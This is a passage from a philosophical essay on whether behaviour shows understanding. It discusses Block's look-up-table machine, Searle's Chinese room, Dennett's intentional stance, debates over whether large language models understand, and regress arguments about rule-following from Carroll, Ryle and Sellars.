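Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, begins by improving Turing's test, because human judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist. It looked for words such as "father" and replied with a stock question about them. His secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and considers defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He then describes a machine that fits this definition.

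A team of programmers with unlimited time and money lists every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When somebody types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. When the person types again, it finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one and types the fourth. It repeats this until the hour is up.

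The list covers everything that anyone could have typed, so better questions would not have caught the machine out. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. Onlookers may take the man for a genius until they learn how he does it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. (He doesn't think that the borrowing is essential. If the list had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, the machine would still only be looking things up.)

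Nobody could build it, because the list of strings would be too long. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible strings of 100 words, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, which the programmers would leave out, but the list would still be far too long to store. Block starts from an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and assumes a hundred sentences in an hour's conversation, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He also describes a smaller machine that stores only one reply to each remark, so the number of possibilities depends only on the questioner's fifty sentences.

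| What the list covers | Calculation | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Every string of 20 words | (10⁴)²⁰ | 10⁸⁰ |
| Every string of 100 words | (10⁴)¹⁰⁰ | 10⁴⁰⁰ |
| An hour of talk, all sensible conversations | (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
| An hour of talk, one reply to each remark | (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

Even if each atom could hold a whole entry, the universe would run out of room at strings of twenty words.

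Block replies that this doesn't matter, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. That seems right. But the size matters a great deal to someone who meets an actual machine and wants to know what is producing its replies. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, a 2015 defence of such tests, calls the possibility of memorised behaviour the best argument against them. After an hour's free conversation with a machine the size of a house, that person can rule out a complete list, but not a short list combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's, which Block thought might do as well as a bored or distracted human being.

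Another objection is that the machine runs out of replies after an hour, whereas a person could go on. Block points out that people die, and that the programmers could make the list long enough to last a lifetime. The critic may answer that a person with endless life and memory would never run out of replies. Block agrees, because the critic is now appealing to the mechanisms inside people.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's use of language, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One might say in support that when the machine types "it's raining", somebody chose those words long ago without checking the weather. This argument succeeds against a machine that only types. But Block also imagines a robot with a listed response to every series of sights and sounds its sense organs can distinguish, and that robot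 would mention the rain when it rained.

### The Chinese room

Block's argument concerns one very stupid program, whereas Searle's (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, is meant to cover all programs. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols, which mean nothing to him, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more symbols. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes other symbols back. To the people outside, the symbols they send in are questions and the ones they get back are answers, as good as a native speaker's. Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

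Searle's argument doesn't depend on the rulebook being a look-up table, which is how *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes it. He could just as well be following rules for keeping notes, drawing inferences and revising the rules themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, his wider target is functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, no matter what it is made of. Block has his own doubts about functionalism but doesn't go as far as Searle. He thinks some systems in which a person shuffles symbols are intelligent, and others aren't because the causes and effects among their states don't match those among our mental states.

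The most common answer to Searle is the *systems reply*, which holds that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argues, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

That doesn't quite follow. Suppose the memorised program answers, in Chinese, that it hates hamburgers, while Searle says in English that he loves them. His head now contains the causes of two different sets of answers, and he knows one set only as shapes. He may be right that nothing in him understands the Chinese, but his evidence is only that he himself doesn't, which is consistent with the systems reply. The example also makes the system hard to imagine, because a rulebook good enough for the job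 would be enormous, and a man working by hand might need years to make a simple request.

The *robot reply* is that the program lacks a connection with the world, so its designers should put the computer into a robot with cameras and arms. Searle notes that people who make this reply concede that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and sees only more symbols.

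Again he looks for understanding in the man. But suppose some pattern of symbols in the robot occurs when a hamburger is in front of it, steers the arm towards the hamburger, and sometimes occurs by mistake when there is only a bun. That pattern meets the definition of a representation, whether or not the man knows what it is for. The robot would then have at least practical possession of some relations, such as near and far, which is all that Whewell granted the dog.

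### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

Searle also holds that brains give rise to intentionality, in animals as well as in people, and that a machine could have it only if its causal powers matched those of a brain. He doesn't say which powers these are, so his view gives little help in deciding whether a new kind of machine has intentionality.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle draws a contrast that sounds much like Whewell's "as if", though the comparison is ours. A person who has drunk nothing all day is thirsty, while a lawn that nobody has watered for a week is "thirsty" only in a manner of speaking. Searle says that the person has *intrinsic intentionality*, a real state directed at water, and that the lawn has only *as-if intentionality*. (Words on a page are a separate case, since they really are about something, but only because people use them that way.) He warns that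 if we refuse to make this distinction, we will have to say that water running downhill wants to get to the bottom and cleverly picks the easiest route.

Whewell separated dogs from human beings because dogs can't contemplate what guides them. Searle instead groups dogs with human beings because both have brains, and he groups computers with lawns, which have no minds.

The lawn is a convenient example for Searle because "the lawn wants water" predicts nothing that "the soil is dry" doesn't. A chess computer is a harder case, because the easiest way to predict its next move, and for most people the only way, is to suppose that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen.

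### The intentional stance

Dennett based a theory of mind on the chess computer. In papers from 1971 onwards, he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. An engineer can work from its physics. Someone who knows what it is designed for can assume that it will work as designed, as people do with alarm clocks. Or one can take the *intentional stance*, which means working out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in plenty of detail has beliefs, and that there is no further fact about whether it *really* has them.

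Dennett thought that beliefs are real, not just an observer's interpretation. Suppose a woman takes a phone call from her husband and hears that he is bringing his boss home to dinner. A neighbour who overhears can predict that a car with two people in it will arrive within the hour, probably with a bottle of wine. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would make the same prediction after far more work, but if they had no notion of belief or desire, they would miss something real. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explained that a pattern is real if some description of the facts is shorter than a complete list of them, even if the description gets a few facts wrong.

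On this view, a dog that clears narrow ditches and refuses wide ones believes that the wide ones are wide. Whewell's "as if" no longer marks a boundary, because anything that acts in enough ways as if it had a belief does have it. But beliefs may differ in how much behaviour they let us predict. Crediting the dog with a belief about a ditch lets us predict its leaps and refusals. Crediting the woman at the stepping stones with a belief about them also lets us predict where she will point when a friend asks the way, what she will draw on a map, and whether she will say next week that a child could cross. Whewell's distinction becomes one of degree, with the competence without comprehension that Dennett finds in termites towards the lower end.

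The idea that understanding comes in degrees fits the animals better than a sharp line does. A digger wasp that remembers nine nests and a rat that stops working for spoiled food both fall between the lamb and the geometer. Whewell might still object that no number of well-judged leaps amounts to proving a theorem. Dennett could answer that proving theorems is also behaviour, and that a large enough difference of degree can matter as much as a difference in kind.

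Block's machine is the harder problem for Dennett. Anyone who knows Aunt Bertha can correctly predict its answer to any question by supposing that it believes what she believes. Its replies show the same pattern of opinions as hers. The intentional stance therefore gives us no way to distinguish the machine from a thinker.

Dennett could accept that the machine has beliefs, but in 1978, commenting on an early version of Block's paper, he instead suggested redefining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that this concedes his point, since the new definition sets a condition on how the machine works. He adds that the condition is either too weak or too strong. If a system only has to delay the exponential growth for long enough, some version of his machine may qualify, but if it has to avoid that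 growth altogether, the definition may exclude human beings.

A better defence of the intentional stance is that, in a universe of limited size, the behaviour itself rules out the list. A thing the size of a head has no room to store the conversations, so if it can talk like Aunt Bertha for an hour, something in it must exploit the same regularities that make her predictable. This makes Block's machine much less of a worry in practice, but it leaves open what process produces the behaviour. Block describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the motion of every particle in her body, which needs no exponential search. He doubts that the computer would be thinking her thoughts, though he admits he hasn't fully argued for this.

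### Are language models look-up tables?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports that these models reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests. Philosophers disagree about what this shows. According to *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026), some infer that the models think, some say that they pass without being intelligent, and some deny that they have passed.

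On the most dismissive view, an LLM is a practical approximation to Block's machine. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this the most parsimonious explanation, which recalls Morgan's canon. Taken literally, the view is false. Millière and Buckner accept that LLMs store some of their training text word for word, but there is a limit to how much the models can memorise, and they also produce text that occurs nowhere in their training data. *Representation in large language models* points out that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12.

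The goal that shaped a system does not show how the system works. Another common argument confuses the two by claiming that, because an LLM learns only to predict the next word, that is all it does. Millière and Buckner call this the *redescription fallacy*. By the same reasoning, all a honeybee does is leave descendants, because natural selection favours nothing else. The argument also leaves out an LLM's later training, which rewards other things, such as following instructions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, add that representing some physics might be a good way to predict the next word of a physics textbook.

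That is only a possibility, and a more careful sceptic can accept all of it. The sceptic may still suggest that an LLM handles new questions by blending remembered answers to similar ones, and fails when nothing similar was in its training. Millière and Buckner distinguish *performance*, what a system does on a given occasion, from *competence*, the underlying ability. Performance is evidence of competence, but further facts can overturn that evidence. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have picked up a superficial cue that happens to go with the right answers. A failure can also mislead, because a system may have the ability but fail when something else interferes.

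Good experiments can still eliminate particular explanations. For example, researchers can test whether a model gives a higher probability to "are" or "is" after the words "The keys to the cabinet". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will give "is" the higher probability, but modern LLMs tend to favour "are". Their training data might have contained enough similar sentences for them to copy, so researchers trained small models only on text in which the subject and verb are next to each other. These models still favoured the right verb when many words separated it from the subject, which neither matching the nearest noun nor copying familiar sentences can explain.

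Other experiments are evidence against understanding in the models. Millière and Buckner cite models that could solve advanced mathematical problems but stumbled on altered versions of the old question whether a kilogram of metal weighs more than a kilogram of feathers. Such mistakes suggest that the models gave a familiar answer instead of reasoning. But people also tend to accept a bad argument when they believe its conclusion, and we don't conclude from this that people can't reason. In one comparison, LLMs made the same kind of mistake as people, on much the same problems.

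Unstable behaviour is a particular problem for anyone who follows Dennett, because it weakens the pattern in behaviour that he takes belief to consist in. Small changes in the wording of a question can change an LLM's answer. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this as perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that LLMs have beliefs and desires. They consider two replies. One is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs, and the other is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers. Both replies can be made to fit almost any transcript, which is a reason to look for other kinds of evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein expect the question to be easier to settle by studying what happens inside the models, to which researchers have complete access.

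### Is the intelligence in the people who wrote the text?

Block attributed his machine's apparent intelligence to its programmers. The sociologist Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne make a similar claim about LLMs in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026). They argue that the intelligence "is in the humans not the LLMs", and that the models seem to get cleverer mainly because people keep writing down more of what they understand.

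Collins and Thorne's main example of what people don't write down comes from physics. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. It looked professional, but they all decided to ignore it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and something about the style struck them as cranky. Collins and Thorne think that physicists learn to make such judgements largely by talking to one another, in groups that no LLM has joined.

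They also ran a test based on the Monty Hall problem. A contestant on a game show chooses one of three closed doors, knowing that one hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers her the chance to switch. She should switch, because her first choice has a one-in-three chance of being right and the other closed door has a two-in-three chance. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could have seen the car. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne suspect this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or because developers had corrected the mistake by hand.

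To check, they needed a puzzle that nobody had discussed. In theirs, the survivors of an apocalypse play the game, and the question is again whether the contestant should switch. In late April 2025 they put it to 20 LLMs, and all 20 recommended switching. A few mentioned the apocalypse, but none considered that a survivor might prefer the goat. Ten people did, some of them pointing out that goats give milk and that petrol would be hard to find. A contestant who wants a goat should keep her first box, which has a two-in-three chance of containing one. (One person proposed switching to the box that the host had opened, where the goat was already on view.)

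The difference is striking, but the comparison was uneven. Collins and Thorne left out four of the fourteen people who replied, including two who answered yes or no without giving a reason. One of those two may have been thinking the same thing as the models. Collins and Thorne had also explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people beforehand, which made the apocalypse stand out as new. And the models' answer isn't wrong if the survivors are playing by the usual rules, under which the car is the prize. The test mainly shows that people took an odd detail as a hint and the models didn't.

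Developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones, so the result describes the LLMs of early 2025. Repeating the test now would tell us little, because the puzzle and its answer have been published. Collins and Thorne predicted that models would soon get it right for that reason. Their explanation is hard to refute with any published puzzle, because they can attribute a failure to a lack of understanding and a later success to the models having read about the puzzle. A fairer test would use a steady supply of new puzzles that nobody publishes until the models have answered them.

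Collins and Thorne's broader claim, that LLMs fail as soon as they are asked a question nobody has written about, is no longer tenable. By late 2026, AI models had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Nobody had found those proofs before, so the models can't have absorbed them from people. Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call *hypernormal* science, in which experts agree so completely on methods that progress is a matter of solving set puzzles. They could try to include mathematics in this exception, but it would then cover some of the hardest thinking that people do, and it would be difficult to maintain that all the intelligence was in the human sources.

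Learning from others can't by itself rule out understanding, or no student would understand anything. Block thought that if a machine, unlike his own, had general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would belong to it, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents who raised her. So it matters whether people gave an LLM the answer or only the material from which it learned to work answers out. A right answer to one puzzle looks the same either way. New puzzles can rule out one kind of copying after another, as the size of the universe rules out Block's list, but they don't show which of the remaining processes produced the answer. Block, Searle and Dennett disagree about which of those processes would count as understanding.

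## Must a creature grasp the rule it follows?

Many philosophers have held that understanding requires a grasp of reasons. A creature with such a grasp does what a rule prescribes because it sees that the rule applies, not by chance. Whewell similarly required an agent with insight to have the relations in mind and act on them. But this demand needs a limit, because a creature that could apply a rule only by grasping a further rule about how to apply it could never start.

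### What the honeybee's dance lacks

A honeybee that has found food dances when she returns to the hive. She runs in a straight line on the vertical comb, waggling her body, then circles back and does it again. The Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch found that the angle between her run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and that a longer run means the food is further away. If the food is 40 degrees to the right of the sun, she runs 40 degrees to the right of straight up. Other bees follow her dance and then fly to roughly the right place.

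In *Rationality* (1964), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett asked what would have to be added to this behaviour before it expressed reasons. Bennett (1986), in *Preface of second edition of Rationality*, recalls that he started with an even simpler creature, wondering why an amoeba that moves north, away from a drop of acid, isn't showing that it thinks there is acid to the south. He had no answer, and spent the summer of 1963 writing to find one.

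In *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*, Dennett explains Bennett's view that rules cover the bees' dances but the bees do not *have* the rules. To have a rule, a creature must be able to break it. A planet that strays from its predicted path has broken no rule, because the mistake is the astronomers'. Bennett therefore imagined bees with *denial behaviour*, something a bee does if and only if it has just watched a dance, or a flight after a dance, that it knows broke the rules.

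Denials must be open to challenge, because otherwise one irresponsible bee could undermine all the colony's reasons by denying them. So Bennett's bees also need a way to object that a bee has given a bad reason, and for that they must understand that a good form of reasoning is good every time. He gave them dances about the past and about danger, dance parts that they could recombine, and finally general statements. One of these bees could argue that there will be danger at the lime tree because there was danger there yesterday and the day before.

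Bennett concluded that only creatures with language have beliefs about the past or general beliefs. A dog that digs up a bone, for example, may remember burying it, but its digging shows only that it expects to find a bone there now. A dog that runs from every wasp may expect each one, as it arrives, to sting, without believing that all wasps sting. By the same reasoning, the digger wasp's memory of her morning visit need only be about what the nest needs. Bennett withdrew the argument in 1976, but ten years later thought he had been too hasty.

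Real bees do something a little like denial. In 2010 the biologist James Nieh reported that foragers attacked at a feeder went home and butted bees dancing for the same place, making a brief piping sound that tends to stop the dance. But the dances they interrupt are accurate. The signal seems to discourage trips to a dangerous place, and nobody has shown that a bee gives it because another bee's dance indicated the wrong angle.

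Dennett's main objection is that Bennett leaves no room for free-floating rationales, which are reasons for a behaviour that the animal itself need not grasp. Some gazelles leap high into the air when a predator chases them. Only a fit gazelle can do this and still escape, so the leap is a reliable sign that the predator should chase another one, though neither animal need know this. Dennett also points out that Bennett's strict view would deny that young children communicate, because they say thousands of things before they clearly have reasons for saying them. This is a good objection to treating the bees' dance as a mere symptom, like shivering. It doesn't show that bees reason, and Dennett agrees with Bennett that they don't.

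### Davidson's dog

The American philosopher Donald Davidson demanded more than Bennett did, arguing in *Rational Animals* (1982) that a creature without language has no beliefs. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this, runs on to the oak and barks up it with its paws on the trunk. Malcolm thought it obvious that the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

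Davidson first asks what the dog believes. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. The dog's barking doesn't show whether it thinks the cat went up the oldest tree. And a creature that believes something about a *tree* must surely have other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow or burn. The dog needn't have any particular one of these beliefs, but if it had none, there would be little reason to say it was thinking of a tree.

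These doubts show that it is hard to put a dog's belief into English, which is compatible with its having one. Davidson's main argument is different, and has three steps:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. It has the concept of belief only if it grasps that what it believes may be false.
3. It can grasp this only if it communicates in a language.

Davidson supports the first step with an example about surprise. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. Davidson says the man can be surprised only if he realises that his belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. He argues that any creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise, so it must have the concept of belief.

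This step is doubtful, because changing one's mind is different from noticing that one has changed it. The chimpanzees that discounted a rattle after seeing the stone may have corrected a mistake without thinking that they had made one. If surprise means only being startled and searching when an expectation fails, many animals can be surprised. If it means thinking "I was wrong", Davidson still has to show that nothing can have a belief unless it can think that. Children under four usually fail tests of whether they understand that somebody else has a false belief, but it would be odd to conclude that a three-year-old who tells her father where his keys are has no belief about them.

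For the third step, Davidson uses a comparison with surveying. From one position, a person can tell the direction of a distant object but not how far away it is. A second position fixes the distance, because the two lines of sight cross at the object. Davidson suggests that, in the same way, two speakers who respond to the same thing and to each other can each come to see that there is a shared world and that either of them may be wrong about it. He can't think of another way to get the idea of objective truth, but he admits he can't prove that this is the only one.

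Davidson allows us to explain a dog's behaviour by its beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's course by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, and might have no better explanation. Davidson says that this person would be justified but wrong, because the people who built the missile had that desire and the missile didn't. The comparison is unfair to the dog. Unless Brougham was right that God directs instinct, nobody designed the dog's chase with a cat in mind, so there is no one else who could hold the belief.

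*Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity* summarises Davidson's view as being that a creature has thought, rationality and language "altogether or not at all". This is hard to reconcile with how children develop, since they seem to acquire all three over several years.

### Reasons that work in only some situations

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued in *Animal action in the space of reasons* (2003) that animals can act for reasons of their own without being able to apply the same reasoning in every context. A monkey that has seen A dominate B, and B dominate C, might work out that A dominates C and act on it. The same monkey might be unable to use the same kind of inference to work out that tree A has more fruit than tree C. Hurley calls such abilities "islands of practical rationality".

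She illustrates the idea with a chimpanzee called Sheba, trained by the psychologist Sarah Boysen. Sheba was shown two dishes of sweets. The dish she pointed to went to another chimpanzee and she got the other one, so she should have pointed to the smaller amount, but she kept pointing to the larger. When Boysen replaced the sweets with the numerals 1 to 4, which Sheba already knew, Sheba immediately began choosing the smaller number. When Boysen brought the sweets back, Sheba pointed to the larger amount again.

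Perhaps Sheba understood the rule but couldn't stop herself pointing at a big pile of sweets. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, answers with a later experiment in which some chimpanzees had to choose between a dish of sweets and a numeral. If impulse were the problem, sweets should be even harder to resist when the alternative is inedible. Three chimpanzees did as well as they had with two numerals. Two others performed at chance, one because it favoured sweets and the other because it favoured numerals. The first three chimpanzees' results support Hurley, but the one that favoured sweets behaved as the impulse explanation predicts.

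Hurley sets two conditions for a reason to be the animal's own. The animal must be able to combine its ends with different means, as a rat does when it stops pressing a lever that no longer brings food. It must also be able to make a mistake. A thermostat meets something like the first condition. But if the room heats up to 22 degrees, nothing in the thermostat itself makes this a failure to hold it at 18 rather than a success in holding it at 22. Hurley thinks an animal can be mistaken if its control system is complicated enough and its abilities evolved to do something in particular. Malcolm's dog has made a mistake because the purpose of the ability it used is to follow cats.

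She grants that this argument isn't conclusive, but points out that language doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose a man reasons correctly about who outranks whom but fails at the same reasoning about fruit. He may have misapplied a general rule, or correctly applied a narrower rule that covers only rank. His words and concepts don't settle which by themselves, because the same question arises about what he means by them.

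People's reasons can also be tied to particular situations. In the psychologist Peter Wason's test, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. People checking the rule must turn over D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break it. Hurley reports that 90 to 95 per cent of people get this wrong. They do much better when a problem of the same form is about whether someone has taken a benefit without meeting the requirement for it.

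The philosopher Kim Sterelny agrees with Hurley that a great deal lies between a reflex and a human agent but doubts, in *Charting control-space*, that everyday notions such as belief and intention are the right ones for describing it. Sterelny may be right, but Hurley's argument still shows that Davidson's demand is too strong. Sheba can use the relation between pointing and getting when the dishes hold numerals, and her failure with sweets is no reason to deny it. This ability does not show that she can also think about that relation when there is nothing to win.

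### The Tortoise and the notebook

So far the question has been how much grasp a creature needs. Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford and wrote the *Alice* books, published a dialogue in 1895 that shows why it can't need grasp at every step. In Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the two characters discuss a step from Euclid's first proposition, which constructs a triangle with three equal sides:

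- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) These two sides of the triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) These two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not yet the conclusion Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force him to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, provided that Achilles writes this down as a third premise, C. But the Tortoise can then ask why he should go from those three premises to Z.

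| The Tortoise accepts | Achilles asks him to add |
|---|---|
| A, B | C: if A and B are true, Z must be true |
| A, B, C | D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true |
| A, B, C, D | E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true |

Each new line states the rule for using the lines before it, but using that line requires another rule. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps and is no closer to the conclusion, Z.

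The first argument needed nothing beyond A and B, and the Tortoise only had to draw the conclusion. Adding C gives him another sentence to accept, but accepting a sentence isn't the same as drawing a conclusion from it. Logicians allow for this by giving a formal system not only axioms, which are sentences, but also at least one rule of inference, which permits a move from some sentences to another. Without such a rule, nobody could prove anything beyond the axioms. Similarly, a computer's memory can hold any number of instructions, but the processor has to carry out the first one without looking up an instruction for doing so.

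According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), nobody replied to Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* in his lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic.

### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), Gilbert Ryle uses Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and the Tortoise to argue against the doctrine that action is intelligent only if thinking about a truth or a maxim guides it. He replaces the Tortoise with a dull pupil who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but can't see that the conclusion follows. The teacher tells him that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil learns this too, but still can't see that the conclusion follows. Ryle says that the pupil lacks an ability, and that no further fact will supply it.

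A bad chess player might memorise every rule and tactical maxim a good player knows and still play badly. He might not think of the right maxim at the right moment, or might not see how to apply it. If applying a maxim intelligently required him first to consider, intelligently, another maxim about how to apply it, he would need a third maxim for the second, and so on without end, so he could never make a move.

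Ryle concludes that knowing *how* to do something comes before knowing *that* something is true, and does not consist in it. People argued validly before Aristotle wrote down any rules of argument, and he could write them down only because people already argued that way.

None of this makes skill mechanical. Ryle distinguishes drill, which teaches a circus seal its tricks, from training, which teaches a recruit to shoot and read a map. The recruit learns what counts as a mistake and how to correct it, so he can keep improving without his instructor. He doesn't clearly fit either of Whewell's two categories, because while he shoots well he is neither contemplating anything about shooting nor acting by instinct.

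In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, their reply to the regress is that Ryle's opponent need not accept that using knowledge requires contemplating it. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without deliberately considering it. A man leaving a room turns the knob because he knows that turning it opens the door, but he need not formulate this thought. Even when people do contemplate what they know, they can do so without intending to, and so without using further know-how.

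This blocks the regress but leaves the problem of Ryle's bad chess player. On Stanley and Williamson's account, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for one to swim. A beginner knows this too if an instructor points to a swimmer and says "you could swim like that", but she may still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that a swimmer knows the same truth under a *practical mode of presentation*, meaning that she thinks of the way of swimming as something to do, and not just as something she sees. Critics object that this brings in the ability under another name. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, adds that one can ask whether the swimmer is using the right mode of presentation, which restarts Ryle's regress.

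Carlotta Pavese has clarified the notion by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations the system can already carry out. A swimmer might represent her stroke in the same way, as a combination of movements she can already make. This account is plausible, but it takes the basic movements for granted. At that level, Ryle and his opponents agree that people must be able to do some things without considering how to do them.

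Not everyone agrees that Ryle has explained reasoning. *Knowing how to reason logically* (Besson, 2025) argues that treating a grasp of logic as a skill doesn't properly describe how ordinary people use what they know when they reason. We can say that a pupil needs an ability without saying what he would be doing if he had it.

### Dancing because of the dance

Wilfrid Sellars, another American philosopher, found a similar regress in learning to speak. If learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, a child would have to understand the rules first. But rules are sentences, so the child would need a language in which to understand them, and another language to learn that one. Yet it is no accident that English-speaking children say "red" when they see tomatoes, so their words don't merely happen to conform to the rules either.

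Sellars (1954) proposes a third possibility in *Some Reflections on Language Games*, using the bee's dance as his example. Each turn and waggle occurs *because* it is part of the dance, though the bee doesn't intend to perform the dance or know that there is one. Some earlier bees happened to have nervous systems that produced these movements in this order. The whole pattern helped their colonies survive, so later bees inherited it. The pattern therefore helps explain why a bee now makes each movement, without requiring anything in the bee to represent the pattern. Sellars later called such behaviour *pattern-governed*.

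With a child, training takes the place of natural selection. Parents approve when the child says "red" in front of a tomato and correct her when she says it in front of a cucumber. In time she says it at the right moments because that is how the word works in English, though she couldn't state the rule. Her parents can state it, and so can she once she has learned enough words to talk about words. She can then obey a rule in the full sense, using abilities she acquired before she could do so.

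In 2023 Shihao Dong and colleagues reported that honeybees with no experienced dancers to follow made larger errors in both angle and distance when they first danced. With practice they got the angles right, but their distance errors lasted for life. This makes the bee more like the child, since its dance seems to need some teaching as well as inheritance. Sellars's account allows for both.

Sellars's account stops the regress, because pattern-governed behaviour doesn't depend on a prior grasp of the pattern. How much more it explains is less certain. Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars never makes clear what the moves in his language games are. Sellars also says little about what changes in a child when she goes from merely fitting a rule to obeying it. As with the honeycomb, the history of the pattern doesn't show what guides the bee now. The bee might be guided by what later philosophers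 call tacit knowledge.

### What insight rests on

Whewell's woman at the stepping stones has insight because she thinks about how wide the gap is before she jumps. Suppose she knows she can clear a metre and judges the gap to be 80 centimetres, so she concludes that she can jump it. She could write down the principle that connects these thoughts. But if she had to consult it before drawing her conclusion, she would need a second principle to apply the first, a third to apply the second, and so on, and she would never reach the conclusion. Insight must therefore rest on abilities that the agent uses without thinking about them.

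Whewell's own theory allows for this, since his laws of thought operate even when nobody attends to them. Ryle, who doesn't mention Whewell in his address, says that the rules of inference are "the rails" of a reasoner's thinking, not places where it stops. Whewell did not draw the consequence for animals. If people reason by principles they aren't thinking about at the time, the fact that a dog isn't thinking about distance can't by itself show that its leap is unintelligent.

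In *Of the Classification of the Sciences* (1902), Peirce accepted the usual opposition between instinct and reason, but added that "we cannot even reason except at the suggestion of instinct". He attributed reasoning to what he called the grouping instinct, a tendency to join one thought to another that fits it. He thought this instinct was so general that its product could to some extent supplement, and almost replace, every other instinct.

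But Peirce's grouping instinct differs from instinct as Whewell understood it, because it works on any subject and because people can also contemplate the principles they reason by. The Tortoise did so when he asked Achilles to write down C, and Aristotle did so more usefully when he set out the rules of the syllogism.

The regress shows that someone who reasons can't examine every principle she uses while she is using it, but she may still be able to examine any one of them at another time. She can check her arithmetic by using her memory, and check her memory by looking in a diary, though she can't check everything at once. Nor do the abilities she relies on have to be inborn, since she acquired many of them through practice. So the regress doesn't show that all understanding is instinct. Hertzberg (2023) concludes in *Acting Automatically* that at least some skills must work without instructions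 to guide them. Others, such as assembling a wardrobe, can still need instructions.

### Reasons that did not move anyone

Whewell's other condition for insight is that the relation an agent has in mind must direct what she does. In 1977 the American psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people's reports of why they acted are often wrong. People usually assume that they can tell from such reports whether the condition is met.

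In one experiment, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The share who chose each pair rose from left to right, at 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent. When asked for their reasons, the shoppers talked about things like the knit or the feel, and none mentioned position. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected them, nearly all said no, often with a worried look.

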